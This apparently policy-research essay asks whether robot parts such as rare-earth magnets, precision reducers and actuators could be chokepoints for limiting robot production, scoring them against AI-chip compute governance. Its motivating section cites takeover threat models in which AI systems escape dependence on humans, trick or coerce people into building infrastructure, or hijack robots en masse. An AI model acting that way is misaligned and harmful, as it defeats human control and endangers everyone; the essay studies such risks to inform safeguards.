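# Robot component supply chains as a means of limiting robot production

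## Why limit robot production, and what a robot is made of

A robot component supply chain is the sequence of mines, foundries, machine shops and chip plants whose products go into a robot's magnets, motors, gearboxes, sensors, batteries and processors. No country has the whole sequence. CSET's *RFI Response*, a filing to the US Commerce Department from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes robot makers as heavily dependent on foreign suppliers, most of which sell mainly to other industries such as cars and aerospace.

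Some people who worry about advanced AI want states to agree to slow the robot buildout, meaning the growth in the number of robots worldwide and in the capacity to make them. Such an agreement needs something that inspectors can count and that violators cannot easily get elsewhere. In AI policy, the usual candidate is the advanced chip, and controlling AI development through chips is called compute governance. The equivalent for robots would be a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that few suppliers perform and that others cannot replace quickly. A chokepoint becomes a lever if someone can use it to limit how many robots are made.

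### The case for slowing down

An AI system today can write software, persuade people and break into computers, but it needs people to do physical work such as replacing a burnt-out transformer. Coefficient Giving, a funder of AI safety work, describes current systems as "bottlenecked by their need for human hands".

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defined a milestone for the end of this dependence, which she calls "self-sufficient AI". It is a population of AI systems that, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots supporting it, could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. The systems would have to keep a power grid running, mine quartz, etch chips and find new materials when the old sources ran out. She thinks they will more likely than not reach this milestone within ten years.

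AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. Coefficient Giving overstates Cotra's view when it credits her with the claim that any durable AI takeover requires self-sufficiency. She allows that AI systems might take control of the world and keep it while humans still did key physical jobs, and that they might trick or coerce people into building the infrastructure they lacked. A shortage of robots is therefore a stronger barrier to extinction than to takeover, and the case for limiting robot production is safer if it rests on the claim about extinction.

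Another argument for limiting robot production does not depend on AI going rogue. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a laboratory for the safety of physical AI, point out that a coup requires soldiers willing to carry it out. Automated forces could cut the number of people who must agree from thousands to a few.

In a later essay for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives a reason to focus on hardware. She expects AI systems to take over AI research first, and she thinks the resulting systems would learn physical skills from very little data. Automating the rest of the AI industry, from mines to chip plants, would then mainly require deploying AI in enough places and "manufacturing enough actuators", the units that move robot joints. If Cotra has the order right, actuator output would help determine how fast this automation happens, at the stage when advocates of restraint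 most want time.

Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), follow the process past that point. Their subject is a loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They divide it into three stages:

- **AI-directed human labour.** Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems advise them in real time and reorganise whole firms. Davidson and Hadshar guess at a gain of about ten times in physical output, with no new robots required.
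- **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Machines now do all the physical work, including the work of making more machines, and the loop closes. On a tentative estimate the robot population might at first double in about a year.
- **Nanotechnology.** Very small devices build a wide range of structures, and do so faster than large machines can.

Limits on robot parts would constrain only robot factories. They would not affect people taking instructions from AI through earpieces, or microscopic machines, because neither needs parts such as gearboxes. Davidson and Hadshar expect builders to move away from the human shape once robots no longer have to fit into workplaces designed for people, so a limit defined around humanoids would become less effective over time. There would also be strong incentives against any limit, since cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease, and rival states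 would compete for the military technology it made possible. Davidson and Hadshar ask readers to treat their work as a rough research note.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee give very different estimates of when AI could become self-sufficient. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and robots, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median is 50 years, and he leaves a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. Six years ago he visited a company whose delivery robots already seemed to work well on the pavements of a university campus. The company has grown since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He argues that humanoid hands remain poor, and that a robot won't be commercially viable if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor. Even once there is a good prototype,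 he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion robots. Cotra replies that poor AI probably holds humanoids back more than poor bodies do, in which case better AI could make existing bodies useful rather quickly.

If Lee is right, physical obstacles already cause much of the delay that a production limit would bring. If Cotra is right, the number of capable robot bodies that exist when the software improves matters most, and a limit would have to take effect while robots still looked harmless.

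*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, addresses a different danger, hijacking. An adversary with advanced AI might be able to take control of millions of robots in homes, streets and warehouses through a single software update. The researchers recommend designing robots safely from the start, favouring specialised machines over general ones, setting minimum levels of security, and banning the worst combinations of features, such as weapons on generally capable civilian robots. They acknowledge that these measures may achieve little. They see no straightforward way to regulate risky combinations of capabilities without hindering innovation. A ban requires agreement that the danger outweighs the economic benefit. Manufacturers can follow the letter of a definition while evading its purpose, and inspectors may struggle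 to audit so many machines.

Easier inspection is probably the best argument for limiting robot production through the supply of components. Inspectors can't visit millions of robots, but if every robot needs a part made in a handful of plants, they could monitor those plants.

### Inside one joint

The energy that moves a humanoid's elbow comes from a battery, which typically holds 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours according to CSET. The battery supplies direct current, but the motor needs three alternating currents, each a third of a cycle behind the last. Drive electronics, which in the simplest design use six power transistors, produce these by switching the battery's current on and off thousands of times a second.

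These currents flow through copper windings in the motor and produce a rotating magnetic field. Permanent magnets on the rotor, the part that turns, follow this field. The torque (turning force) grows with the strength of the magnets multiplied by the current, while the heat in the windings grows with the square of the current. Doubling the magnets' field therefore halves the current needed for the same torque and cuts the heat to a quarter, so designers of compact joints pay for neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnets, the strongest in commercial use. Heat weakens these magnets, sometimes permanently, so magnet makers add the heavy rare earths dysprosium or terbium where a motor will run hot.

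An electric motor of this size turns fast and pushes weakly, whereas an elbow needs the opposite. A precision reducer, a gearbox with almost no play between its teeth, makes the exchange. With a reduction ratio $N$ and an efficiency $\eta$,

$$\tau_{\text{joint}} = \eta N \tau_{\text{motor}}, \qquad \omega_{\text{joint}} = \frac{\omega_{\text{motor}}}{N},$$

where $\tau$ is torque and $\omega$ is speed. A motor that gives 1 newton-metre at 3,000 turns a minute, behind a 100:1 reducer of 75 percent efficiency, moves the joint with 75 newton-metres at half a turn a second.

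Robot makers usually fit such a ratio into an elbow with a strain-wave reducer, or harmonic drive. An oval plug rotates inside a thin, flexible toothed cup and presses it against a rigid toothed ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202 and is held still, each full turn of the plug moves the cup backwards by two teeth, a hundredth of a turn. Heavily loaded joints in industrial arms more often use the RV reducer, a stiffer two-stage gearbox.

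Some humanoid limbs instead use actuators that push and pull in a straight line. In these, a planetary roller screw replaces the reducer. Threaded rollers sit between a screw and a nut, and turning one moves the other in a straight line. The force is $F = 2\pi\eta\tau/\ell$, where $\ell$ is the distance travelled per turn. With the same 1 newton-metre motor, 5 millimetres of travel per turn and 80 percent efficiency, the force is about 1,000 newtons, enough to hold up a 100-kilogram weight.

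Designers can also do without most of the gearing. A reducer with a ratio of $N$:1 multiplies the rotor's effective inertia at the joint by $N^2$, so a 100:1 reducer multiplies it by 10,000, and the joint handles hard landings poorly. Quasi-direct drive uses a large, high-torque motor with a ratio of perhaps 10:1 or less. It needs no precision reducer but requires more magnet material, which matters to anyone trying to limit robot production by controlling only reducers or only magnets.

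The remaining components are position sensors and processors. A position sensor, or encoder, reads the angle of the rotor so that the drive can time its currents. Many joints have a second encoder on the output side, because the reducer flexes a little under load. An error of a tenth of a degree at the shoulder puts a hand 70 centimetres away more than a millimetre out of place. A robot uses two kinds of processor. A cheap microcontroller at the joint compares the measured angle with the commanded one and corrects the current thousands of times a second. A much more powerful computer in the robot's body runs the AI model and sends the commands.

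### Humanoid, arm and warehouse robot compared

Other robots use the same kinds of parts in very different amounts. CSET lists typical parts for three types of machine, and these lists are condensed here. A degree of freedom is one independent direction of movement. Lidar measures distance with a laser.

| | Humanoid | Industrial arm | Warehouse mobile robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Full-body frame, about 20–30 degrees of freedom | Heavy fixed base, 4–7 rigid links | Wheeled platform |
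| Actuators | 20–30 or more high-performance motors, custom gearboxes | 6–7 precision servo motors, industrial gearboxes, brakes | 2–4 drive motors, sometimes a lift |
| Power | Battery, 2–4 kWh | Fixed supply | Battery, 1–3 kWh |
| Computing | Powerful onboard computer with AI processor, many microcontrollers | Industrial controller, safety controller | Navigation computer, motor controllers |
| Sensors | Depth cameras; force, balance and touch sensors; microphones | Encoder at each joint, optional camera | Lidar, cameras, proximity sensors, wheel encoders |
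| Price | $50,000–500,000 | $20,000–150,000 | $15,000–80,000 |

These parts lists are rough, because CSET warns that no standard list exists and each robot company puts together its own, but the differences between robot types are large enough to matter. A shortage of AI processors would hurt humanoids but barely affect industrial arms, which run on simple controllers. Precision gearboxes matter much more to humanoids and arms than to mobile robots. All three types use motors, but a humanoid needs about ten times as many as a mobile robot. A limit on motors would therefore have the most effect, per machine, on humanoids, the type that most resembles a general replacement for human labour.

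### How many robots the world makes

Industrial robots are by far the best-counted kind of robot. Factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025, 11 percent more than in 2024, and the number in operation reached 5 million, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), which uses IFR data, reports that China accounted for 354,000 of the robots installed in 2025, or 59 percent, and that Chinese brands supplied 55 percent of China's share. The IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, according to CursDeGuvernare's Romanian news report *Peste 5 mil. de roboți industriali activi în fabrici, la nivel global*.

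The nearest figure for warehouse robots is a broader count of transport and logistics robots. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) report that almost 250,000 professional service robots were shipped in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. Amazon alone reports a million robots in its operations, though CSET notes that this total includes both mobile platforms and arms that pick and sort, and that companies differ in how they distinguish warehouse robots from industrial robots.

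Counts of humanoid robots conflict. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) reports 16,000 installations that year, more than 80 percent of them in China. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia counted only about 13,000 shipments in the same year. Timing probably doesn't explain the gap, because robots ship before they are installed, so shipments should be the larger number. The two firms may define "humanoid" differently.

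Both counts are already out of date. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports over 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first six months of 2026 and projects more than 50,000 for the full year, whereas CSET's filing referred to hundreds. More than 60 percent of the humanoids shipped in those six months went to entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehousing 5 percent, or roughly 4,000 machines together. Humanoids therefore still contribute very little to production, including the production of other robots.

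A control on parts is better measured in joints than in robots. The 50,000 humanoids projected for 2026 would need 1 to 1.5 million actuators, at 20 to 30 each. The 655,000 industrial robots expected that year would need around 4 to 4.6 million, at six or seven each, or somewhat fewer because some have only four axes. A limit on joint parts today would therefore fall mostly on factory arms, which hardly anyone fears. It would fall mostly on humanoids only once their production passed somewhere between 130,000 and 230,000 a year, about two doublings from the 2026 projection.

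### Denying parts and agreeing a limit

Restricting the supply of the same robot part could serve two different policies. Under denial, one state withholds the part from a rival but keeps building robots itself. Under coordinated restraint, rival states agree to limit robot production, and the state that makes the part rations its own supply as well as its customers'.

Most policy writing on robot supply chains is about denying technology to rivals or protecting one's own country. CSET wrote for an American investigation into whether robot imports threaten national security. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that the United States might counter China's efforts to dominate robotics by, among other things, securing supply chains and preventing exports of sensitive technology. Such measures may be sensible for those purposes, but they do not slow the robot buildout unless the state imposing them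 also limits its own production, and they give the target state a strong reason to develop substitutes. An agreed limit weakens that motive, but it requires the customer to trust that the supplier is not secretly building robots with parts it never exports.

A ceiling on world robot production needs China's consent. If China stopped supplying components to other countries' robot makers, its own production, the largest in the world, would continue. Other countries could stop supplying China, which is the largest market, but it has strong domestic suppliers and a national strategy of self-reliance.

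Few people have studied whether restricting the supply of any one part could cap robot production. CSET finds no data on robot supply or demand comparable to what exists for semiconductors, where researchers have mapped the main firms and chokepoints in detail. In 2026 Coefficient Giving was still offering to fund work on whether any robot components are produced by only one actor and would be hard for others to replicate. It listed the question under national competitiveness.

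## How to test whether a part can serve as a control point

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control AI chips. The chips are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and they come from a very concentrated supply chain. The other inputs to AI do worse on these criteria, largely because anyone who has a dataset or a published algorithm can copy it. The same criteria are a good starting point for testing robot parts.

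Robot parts are also physical goods, so they share some of these advantages. But they raise questions that rarely come up with chips, such as whether a robot could do without the part and whether robot makers buy more than a small share of it.

### Why AI chips are easy to control

Hardware is detectable if outsiders can find it without the owner's help. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips working together, and outsiders can find them because they use so much power. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A system of eight such chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site that size requires permits and a large grid connection, and satellite images will usually show it. An owner could still hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building doesn't reveal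 what its computers are used for.

Robot parts have no such signature. A gearbox in a crate uses no power, so inspectors would have to start at the plants that make the parts and trace them from there. Tracing could be difficult, since *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (Bethel, 2026) finds a pronounced gap in the methods needed to verify robot components of uncertain origin. A simple measure of detectability is the number of plants inspectors would have to monitor to cover 90 percent of world output.

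A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. The holder of an AI chip can disconnect it from the network, and a chip that is busy with one user's calculation can't do another's. Only a few holders matter, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Most customers rent their computing power. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an 80,000 Hours interview from the time of GPT-4, Heim points out that a cloud company can cut off a customer at any moment, whereas a chip that has left the country is much harder to control. Robot parts are like exported chips, because once a robot maker has bought a motor, nobody can switch it off remotely unless the drive electronics allow it. The excludability of a part can be measured by leakage,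 the share of the controlled part that reaches robot makers despite the control.

AI chips are quantifiable because people can count them and rate their performance. Analysts convert counts of different models into H100 equivalents so they can add them together. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a world total of more than 15 million in January 2026. Most chip companies don't disclose exact sales, so Epoch AI estimates the total from sources such as reported revenue, often with significant uncertainty.

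Robot joints have no such common unit. A million actuators would be enough for 33,000 humanoids with 30 each or 167,000 industrial arms with six each, a fivefold difference. Dividing the most robots that a given supply could support by the fewest gives a usable measure of how well a limit on the part translates into a limit on robots. A ratio closer to one is better.

The supply chain for AI chips has fewer companies at each earlier stage. Nvidia designs most of the chips, but foundries, which manufacture chips for other companies, make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. It prints the finest patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Sastry and colleagues note that these machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A government with influence over ASML can therefore affect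 every leading-edge foundry without dealing with the many companies that buy chips. The United States and its allies already do this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes export controls, which cover both AI chips and EUV machines, as the hardware control that governments have implemented most fully.

### Putting a number on concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

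$$H = \sum_i s_i^2.$$

A monopoly has an index of 1, and ten equal suppliers have an index of 0.1. The inverse, $1/H$, is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index.

Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025, in thousands of H100-equivalents: Nvidia 2,960, Google 976, AMD 226, Amazon 221 and Huawei 132. Dividing each by the total of 4,515 gives

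$$H = 0.656^2 + 0.216^2 + 0.050^2 + 0.049^2 + 0.029^2 \approx 0.48,$$

or about two equal suppliers. For foundries, the shares in Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* for the first quarter of 2026 (TSMC 73 percent, Samsung 7, SMIC 5 and smaller firms behind them) give an index of about 0.54. That includes foundries making simple chips. At the leading edge TSMC has nearly 90 percent, according to International Business Times' *10 Best AI Chip Makers 2026*, a weak source whose number agrees with the one Sastry and colleagues give for 2020. If Samsung had all the rest, the index would be 0.82. For EUV machines it is 1.

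The result depends heavily on how the market is defined. In *Foundry 2.0*, Zeng (2026) expects TSMC to have 44 percent in 2026 of a wider market that includes companies manufacturing their own chips. Under that definition, TSMC's contribution to the index drops from 0.53 to 0.19, although AI companies have no more alternatives than before. For robot parts, the market should include only suppliers whose products a robot maker could use. Counting every gear manufacturer would make precision reducers look far more replaceable than they may be.

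States impose export controls, so the suppliers' countries also matter. Four of the five chip designers above are American, and grouping the five by country raises the index from 0.48 to 0.94. A part with twenty competing suppliers, all in one country, would have a low index when calculated by company, but that country's government would have almost complete control over the supply.

### What robot parts add to the test

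A part that is easy to find and comes from a single supplier is still useless for limiting robot production if designers can leave it out. AI chips are hard to leave out. The computing power used to train notable AI systems has doubled about every six months since 2010, and developers pay for it because larger training runs have reliably produced better models. Even so, Sastry and colleagues think a determined developer might link together many gaming chips instead and accept some loss of performance. For a robot part, the test is how much more a robot that does the same job without it would cost, as a percentage of the original price. Quasi-direct drive, which needs no precision reducer, is an obvious case to check. The extra cost should include the value of any work the redesigned robot can no longer do.

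Capping a part's total output may not limit robot production if robots account for only a small share of demand for the part. Suppose robot makers buy 2 percent of the world's output of some bearing, and an agreement halves that output. The remaining supply is still 25 times what robot makers need, and they can get enough by outbidding other customers. If robots account for a share $r$ of demand, a cap on total output is certain to limit robot production only when it falls below $r$ of the original level. In this example, governments would have to cut output of the bearing by more than 98 percent, which would also eliminate most of the other products that contain it.

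AI chips also made up a small share of their market not long ago. Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 1 percent of all high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Regulators could still license them without affecting phones, because they differ from phone chips in ways that are easy to specify, such as processing speed and the capacity to exchange data with other chips. Where robot makers use the same part as car makers, regulators would have to check each buyer, which is more work and allows more leakage. But robots' share of demand will rise as more of them are built, so a cap that would be far too expensive today might become practical later.

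Replacement time is the number of months that buyers who are cut off from a part need to find it elsewhere, build it themselves or design around it. To make estimates comparable, one can count the months until buyers have regained 90 percent of their former supply at adequate quality. A high Herfindahl index doesn't guarantee a long replacement time, because a single company may supply the whole world with a simple part that nobody else has bothered to make.

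China's replacement time for AI chips seems to be longer than 36 months. The United States began restricting sales to China in October 2022, and more than three years later, Huawei, the only Chinese company in Voronoi's ranking, accounted for 3 percent of shipments. This estimate is rough because the ranking omits smaller Chinese designers. Chinese companies also smuggled chips, bought models that the controls didn't cover and rented computing power abroad, which made replacements less urgent.

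The wait for an alternative to TSMC may be getting shorter. Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* reports that TSMC's customers have no alternative with comparable volume and yield (the proportion of chips that work). It forecasts that Intel's most advanced process will reach normal industry yields only in 2027. But TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that Intel and Samsung both brought chips from their newest generation of processes to market in early 2026, before TSMC. They haven't yet gained market share on TSMC. Focus Taiwan, citing TrendForce's figures, reports that TSMC extended its lead in the second quarter while Samsung's share slipped to 5.9 percent. A rival can evidently have a working process well before it can take over TSMC's orders.

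Finally, whether a control gets used depends on who holds it. One can record which states could impose it and what share of the final product they use themselves. For AI chips, the United States has most of the designers and, through its cloud companies, most of the computing power, so it would bear much of the cost of any general limit. So far it has used its position to deny chips to rivals. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it would be "senseless" to deny computing power to the domestic economy, but coordinated restraint requires the holder to do something close to that. The experience with chips therefore shows that controlling hardware can hold a rival back, but not that a state will use the same control on itself. The problem could be worse for robots, since China is the largest market for them and may also hold several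 of the important parts.

### The scorecard

Some weaknesses disqualify a part on their own, so adding up the answers to these eight questions as a score would be a mistake. A part that rivals can copy in three months cannot serve as a control point, however few companies make it today, and neither can a part that designers can easily omit. Other weaknesses are less serious because they can be offset. If robots account for only a small share of the part's sales, close checks on buyers can make up for it, and if the part is hard to recognise, a good system of serial numbers can help. The last column is for the robot part under examination.

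| Question | Measure | AI chips | Robot part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors find it? | Plants to monitor for 90% of output | A few leading-edge plants; large data centres are visible too | |
| Can a holder keep it from others? | Leakage | Known smuggling, total uncertain | |
| Does counting it limit the product? | Most robots per given supply ÷ fewest | Good common unit (H100-equivalents), but stock only estimated | |
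| How concentrated is supply? | Herfindahl index, by company and by country | Designers 0.48 by company, 0.94 by country; leading-edge foundries about 0.82; EUV machines 1 | |
| Is it necessary? | Extra cost of doing without | High for leading models; weaker chips are a partial substitute | |
| Who else needs it? | Robots' share of demand | Under 1% of high-end chips in 2022, but easy to tell apart | |
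| How soon can buyers replace it? | Months to regain 90% of supply | Probably over 36 for China | |
| Who holds it, and do they want restraint? | Controlling states and their share of final use | US, Taiwan, Netherlands; US is also the largest user | |

AI chips do well on concentration and replacement time but poorly on the holder's motives. A robot part doesn't have to match them on every criterion. For example, a part that took only a year to replace could still be useful to governments that wanted a year to negotiate.

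### Objections to the benchmark

Critics of compute governance doubt that even chips are a lasting control point. Ball accepts that American export controls have worked reasonably well so far, but he argues that they led China to invest more aggressively in its own chip industry. He considers it inevitable that China will build a complete leading-edge supply chain, and the controls will then stop working. Smuggling and legal loopholes also prompted the US government to expand rules on a small range of products into a plan for regulating the spread of advanced chips worldwide within about two years. DeepSeek's models showed, at least in part, that a Chinese company could get near the frontier despite the controls. Supporters of the controls told Ball and others that the real aim is to limit how widely China can use AI, since wide use takes far more chips than developing one model.

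*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) draws almost the opposite lesson from the same supply chain. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an internationally agreed halt to frontier AI development. He argues that governments should protect the supply chain's concentration before they need it, because inspectors have few sites to watch as long as a few plants make all the advanced chips. Finding chips that companies have already sold is much harder. He therefore wants export controls on chipmaking equipment, and says governments should at least keep it out of countries unlikely to accept future inspections. He expects that any spread of production would be difficult to reverse. He also warns that states which see a ban coming might stockpile chips, and that nobody will know in advance when it will be too late to act.

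Ball's and Barnett's positions conflict less than they seem to. A country denied chips has a reason to make its own, but it is less able to do so if it is also denied the machines that make them. How much less able depends on how hard those machines are to copy. EUV lithography is an extreme case, and Barnett thinks an easier way of making AI chips is unlikely to appear soon, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. A test of a robot part should therefore also apply the scorecard to the machine tools that make it. If ordinary machine tools are enough, Ball's objection is probably decisive against long-term denial. It is weaker against coordinated restraint, though a country that has agreed to a limit may still want its own supply chain as insurance. Even without controls, a growing robot market attracts new suppliers, so an industry that is concentrated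 now could have many suppliers by the time controls are imposed.

Rising efficiency is harder to answer in the case of chips. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability, and Barnett cites estimates that range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 each year. If the factor is $a$, a training run that takes $C_0$ chips today will take

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{a^t}$$

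chips of the same type after $t$ years. A run on 10,000 chips would need about 370 after three years at the slow rate. At the fast rate it would need three after only two years, and no inspector could find them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose that experts regularly lower the permitted amount to keep up. This helps for a while, but it brings ever smaller collections of chips under supervision. The introduction to Heim's interview gives compute governance a decade or two before home computers are enough to train dangerous models. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

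Robots are less exposed to this problem because better software doesn't reduce the torque needed to lift a 10-kilogram box. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a chip control that fails once may fail permanently. Robots can't be copied like files, and each additional one needs another full set of joints. Software could still weaken a limit on parts by getting more work out of each robot, or by correcting for cheap, imprecise gearboxes that nobody controls. The second effect would show up in the scorecard as a falling cost of doing without the part.

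Limits on the most advanced hardware can also miss dangerous systems that don't need it. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can but took about a hundredth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. A cap on high-grade robot parts would similarly do little to limit crude machines that are good enough for a single job, including a military one.

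Sastry and colleagues also warn that central authority over a crucial resource can help governments suppress dissent, and that companies may try to exploit the rules. A state that rationed robot parts for the whole world could favour its own manufacturers while claiming to enforce an agreed limit. Other states would expect this, and those with the money would start building their own supply before signing any agreement.

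## Rare-earth magnets: how much a robot needs and who can supply it

NdFeB magnets come closer than most robot parts to being made in a single country. In 2024, China made 94 percent of the world's sintered magnets, the kind that strong motors need, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 report *Rare earth elements*. But robot makers buy only a small share of those magnets, and a designer who can't get them has other options.

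### What the rare earths do

An NdFeB magnet is about two-thirds iron by weight, and the iron supplies most of its magnetism. Iron alone makes a poor permanent magnet because a nearby magnet or current easily reverses its magnetism. The light rare earths neodymium and praseodymium prevent this by forming a crystal with iron and boron that keeps the magnetism fixed along one axis.

Engineers compare magnets by energy product, which grows roughly with the square of the field a magnet can produce. Ferrite, the cheap ceramic in refrigerator magnets, has about a tenth the energy product of NdFeB, so its field is about a third as strong.

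Heat weakens the hold that keeps a magnet's magnetism along its axis, and the field from the windings of a motor under heavy load can then demagnetise the magnet. A magnet's resistance to demagnetisation is called its coercivity. Heavy rare earths raise coercivity because their atoms, which replace some of the neodymium, hold the magnetism to its axis more firmly. They also make the magnet weaker, because their magnetism points against that of the iron.

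Emerson Alden, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calculated in 2026 how much of each metal a humanoid needs. In his figures, a gram of terbium can replace 2.5 grams of dysprosium but costs over four times as much, so makers keep it for motors that need both high torque and heat resistance. Magnets are graded by heat rating, from N for standard magnets up through M, H, SH, UH, EH and AH. H magnets work up to 120°C and SH magnets up to 150°C.

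Makers can also use less of the heavy metals. A sintered magnet consists of tiny crystal grains, which usually start to lose their magnetism at the surface. In grain-boundary diffusion, the maker coats a magnet with dysprosium or terbium and heats it, so that the metal seeps in between the grains and protects only their surfaces. According to a 2022 US Department of Energy report cited by Alden, this often cuts the amount needed by 50 percent or more.

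### From ore to magnet

Hard-rock mines crush ore and concentrate its rare-earth minerals. Much of the world's supply of heavy rare earths comes instead from clays in southern China and Myanmar, where miners pump an ammonium sulphate solution into the ground and collect what it dissolves. Chemical plants turn either material into a mixed compound of many rare earths.

Separating the rare earths from one another is the hardest chemical step, because they behave almost identically. Plants mix the dissolved rare earths with an organic liquid that takes up some elements slightly more readily than others, and repeat this through dozens or hundreds of stages. Heavy rare earths can require up to 40 times as many stages as light ones.

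The product is a pure oxide, which another plant turns into metal, usually by passing a current through molten salt. Magnet makers melt the metal with iron and boron, cast the alloy into thin flakes and mill them into powder. They press the powder in a magnetic field so that the grains line up, and bake it until it fuses. Then they cut, coat and magnetise the result.

| Step | China's share | Main producers elsewhere |
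|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% in 2024, 59% in 2025 | United States, Australia; Myanmar for heavy rare earths |
| Separation and refining | 91% in 2024, 84% in 2025 | Malaysia, United States |
| Metal and alloy | No separate figure | A few specialist companies |
| Sintered magnets | 94% in 2024 | Japan, about 5% |

The 2025 shares come from the IEA's July 2026 outlook, as summarised in *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a review by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Refining became less concentrated because new projects started in the United States and output rose in Malaysia.

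Other sources put China's share of mining higher. Andaman Partners' *Rare Earths Remain a China-Controlled Supply Chain Despite Diversification Efforts* (2026) puts it at 69 percent for 2025. Opportimes (2026) reports consistent tonnages of rare-earth oxide: 270,000 in China, 51,000 in the United States, 29,000 in Australia and 22,000 in Myanmar. The tonnages cover all rare earths, while the IEA's 2024 share covers only the four used in NdFeB magnets, which probably explains most of the difference.

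Japan's share of magnet production is also uncertain. One figure is 5 percent, but an unnamed official told S&P Global that Japan makes about 15 percent of *advanced* magnets and alloys. Japanese companies concentrate on high-performance magnets, which robot joints need, so robot makers may have somewhat more choice of supplier than China's 94 percent share suggests.

The Herfindahl index by country, calculated from the IEA's shares, is about 0.4 for mining, at least 0.71 for refining in 2025 and 0.89 for magnets. The figure for magnets is close to the 0.94 for AI chip designers. China and Myanmar together mine about 83 percent of heavy rare earths, and Myanmar alone mines over 40 percent. Most of Myanmar's mining is informal, but its miners have long sent their material to China for processing.

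China already has much of the inspection system that a production cap would need. By 2024 it had given all quotas for mining heavy rare earths from clay to one state-owned company, China Rare Earth Group, and divided the quotas for light rare earths between that company and Northern Rare Earth Group. Officials enforce the quotas with satellite photographs, video cameras, regular inspections and checks on invoices. Since 2025 the government has also required companies to record all flows of rare-earth products in a central database. Foreign inspectors could build on these records but would still need a way to verify them.

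A country that wanted to make its own magnets would also need the equipment. The IEA lists strip casters, electrolysis cells, presses that align the powder, and grain-boundary diffusion equipment among the bottlenecks, and notes that buyers outside China often wait several years for delivery. Only one company outside China supplies diffusion equipment, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price, according to a later IEA summary. New mines take about eight years on average.

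These obstacles are serious, but much easier to overcome than those to building EUV lithography machines. Japan made nearly half of the world's sintered magnets as recently as 2005. Other countries lost this industry mainly because China made magnets more cheaply and at larger scale, and they could rebuild it with enough money and time.

### How much one humanoid needs

Alden starts from published estimates that a humanoid contains 2 to 4.5 kilograms of NdFeB magnet. Robot makers don't disclose which magnet grades they use, so he infers them from a Kollmorgen motor designed partly for robot joints. Its copper coil can reach 155°C, and the magnets stay cooler than the coil, so H or SH is a reasonable guess. He assumes an even split between the two.

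The Department of Energy's table gives 28 grams of dysprosium per kilogram of H-grade magnet and 42 grams for SH. In both grades, light and heavy rare earths together make up 300 grams. Alden assumes that grain-boundary diffusion saves half the dysprosium and that neodymium and praseodymium fill the space. With $M$ for the mass of magnet, $d$ for the dysprosium fraction in the table and $s$ for the fraction saved,

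$$m_{\text{heavy}} = M\,d\,(1-s), \qquad m_{\text{light}} = M\,\big[0.30 - d\,(1-s)\big].$$

The two grades average $d = 0.035$. With $s = 0.5$, each kilogram of magnet contains 17.5 grams of heavy rare earths and 282.5 grams of light rare earths. A humanoid with 2 kilograms of magnet needs 35 grams of heavy and 0.57 kilograms of light rare earths, and one with 4.5 kilograms needs 79 grams and 1.3 kilograms.

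The light figure is fairly solid. Without any dysprosium saving it falls only to between 0.53 and 1.2 kilograms. The heavy figure depends much more on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Heavy rare earth per kg of magnet | Per humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Alden's: H and SH equally, half saved | 17.5 g | 35–79 g |
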